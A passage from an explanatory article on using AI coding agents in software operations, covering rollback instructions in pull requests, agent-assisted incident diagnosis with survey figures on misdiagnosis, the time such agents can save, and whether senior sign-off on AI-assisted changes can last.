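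Hall recommends that each pull request explain what changed for users or other systems, what happens if a dependency is slow or unavailable, and how to recognise a fault and undo the change. For the shop's shipping rule, the last answer might be, "If shipping income falls sharply, switch off `new-shipping-rule`. The old rule then applies to new orders." An engineer who has never seen the function can follow those instructions. An agent can draft these answers, but someone should try the instructions on a test system, because a mistake in them would do the most harm during an outage.

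### Using agents to find the cause

Agents can search logs and recent changes much faster than a person. If 350 changes merged in the half hour before a failure, an engineer would need hours just to skim them. Anthropic's incident-response agent found the cause of one failure before the on-call engineer arrived.

They can also be confidently wrong. In Undo's survey, 93% of leaders said that an AI hallucination had led to a wrong diagnosis of an issue. A leader could answer yes after a single mistake, so the figure doesn't show how often diagnoses are wrong. Undo also has an interest in the result because it is developing its own AI-powered diagnosis. *AI code still needs production debugging, report finds* (Knowles, 2026) describes a survey of 200 operations leaders by Lightrun, another debugging company, in which 88% of companies needed two or three manual redeployments to confirm that an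 AI-generated fix worked.

Whether an agent that is sometimes wrong saves time depends on how quickly an engineer can test its answer. Suppose the agent takes five minutes to suggest a cause, testing the suggestion takes ten, and finding the cause without the agent takes an hour. If the agent is right 80% of the time, finding the cause takes 27 minutes on average. If it is right only half the time, the average is still only 45 minutes. But an engineer who skips the test and releases a fix for the wrong cause prolongs the outage and adds another change to investigate.

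The agent should give a prediction along with its diagnosis. If it blames the gift-card code, for example, every failed order should have used a gift card, which one database query can check. It should also list the documents it relied on and their dates, since an outdated wiki page misled an engineer at Amazon. To investigate, the agent needs access to the logs but not permission to change the live service.

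Agents are also useful for building the timeline in an incident report, which can mean putting hundreds of log entries, messages and releases in order. Each line of the timeline should link to the original record, because agents' summaries can be wrong, as Bashi found with its change log. People should work out the cause and choose the remedy themselves, because writing the report may be the first time anyone at the company has had to understand the code.

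### Whether senior sign-off can last

Requiring a senior engineer's approval has serious problems as a permanent rule for all AI-assisted changes, but it is an obvious response to a run of failures. A company can introduce it in a day, and senior engineers are more likely to remember how an old part of the system works.

Suppose ten engineers each submit five AI-assisted changes a day, and two senior engineers must approve them all, splitting the work evenly. At ten minutes a change, each senior engineer spends just over four hours a day on approvals. If the number of changes doubles, that rises to more than eight hours. Hall argues that adding approvers makes the queue longer "without making anyone better informed". A second signature also doesn't help much if the senior engineer only skims the code. One Amazon engineer told Fortune (2026) that people relied on AI so much that "they stop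 reviewing the code altogether".

The rule reported at Amazon also depends on knowing which changes are AI-assisted. When agents write most of the code, nearly every change is AI-assisted, and elsewhere an engineer in a hurry has a reason not to mention the agent. The rule might not have applied to the one retail incident that Amazon connects with AI, because that incident involved no AI-written code.

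AWS's peer review requirement for production access is more likely to last. Requests for access should be much rarer than code changes, and the reviewer answers a narrow question, such as whether this agent needs to be able to delete a live system.

Senior sign-off makes most sense as a temporary measure for the part of the system that has been failing. The company could set an end date, perhaps six weeks away, and record every serious fault the senior engineers catch. If they catch several, the company should find out what they noticed and turn that into a test, a permission or an instruction for the AI reviewer before the end date.
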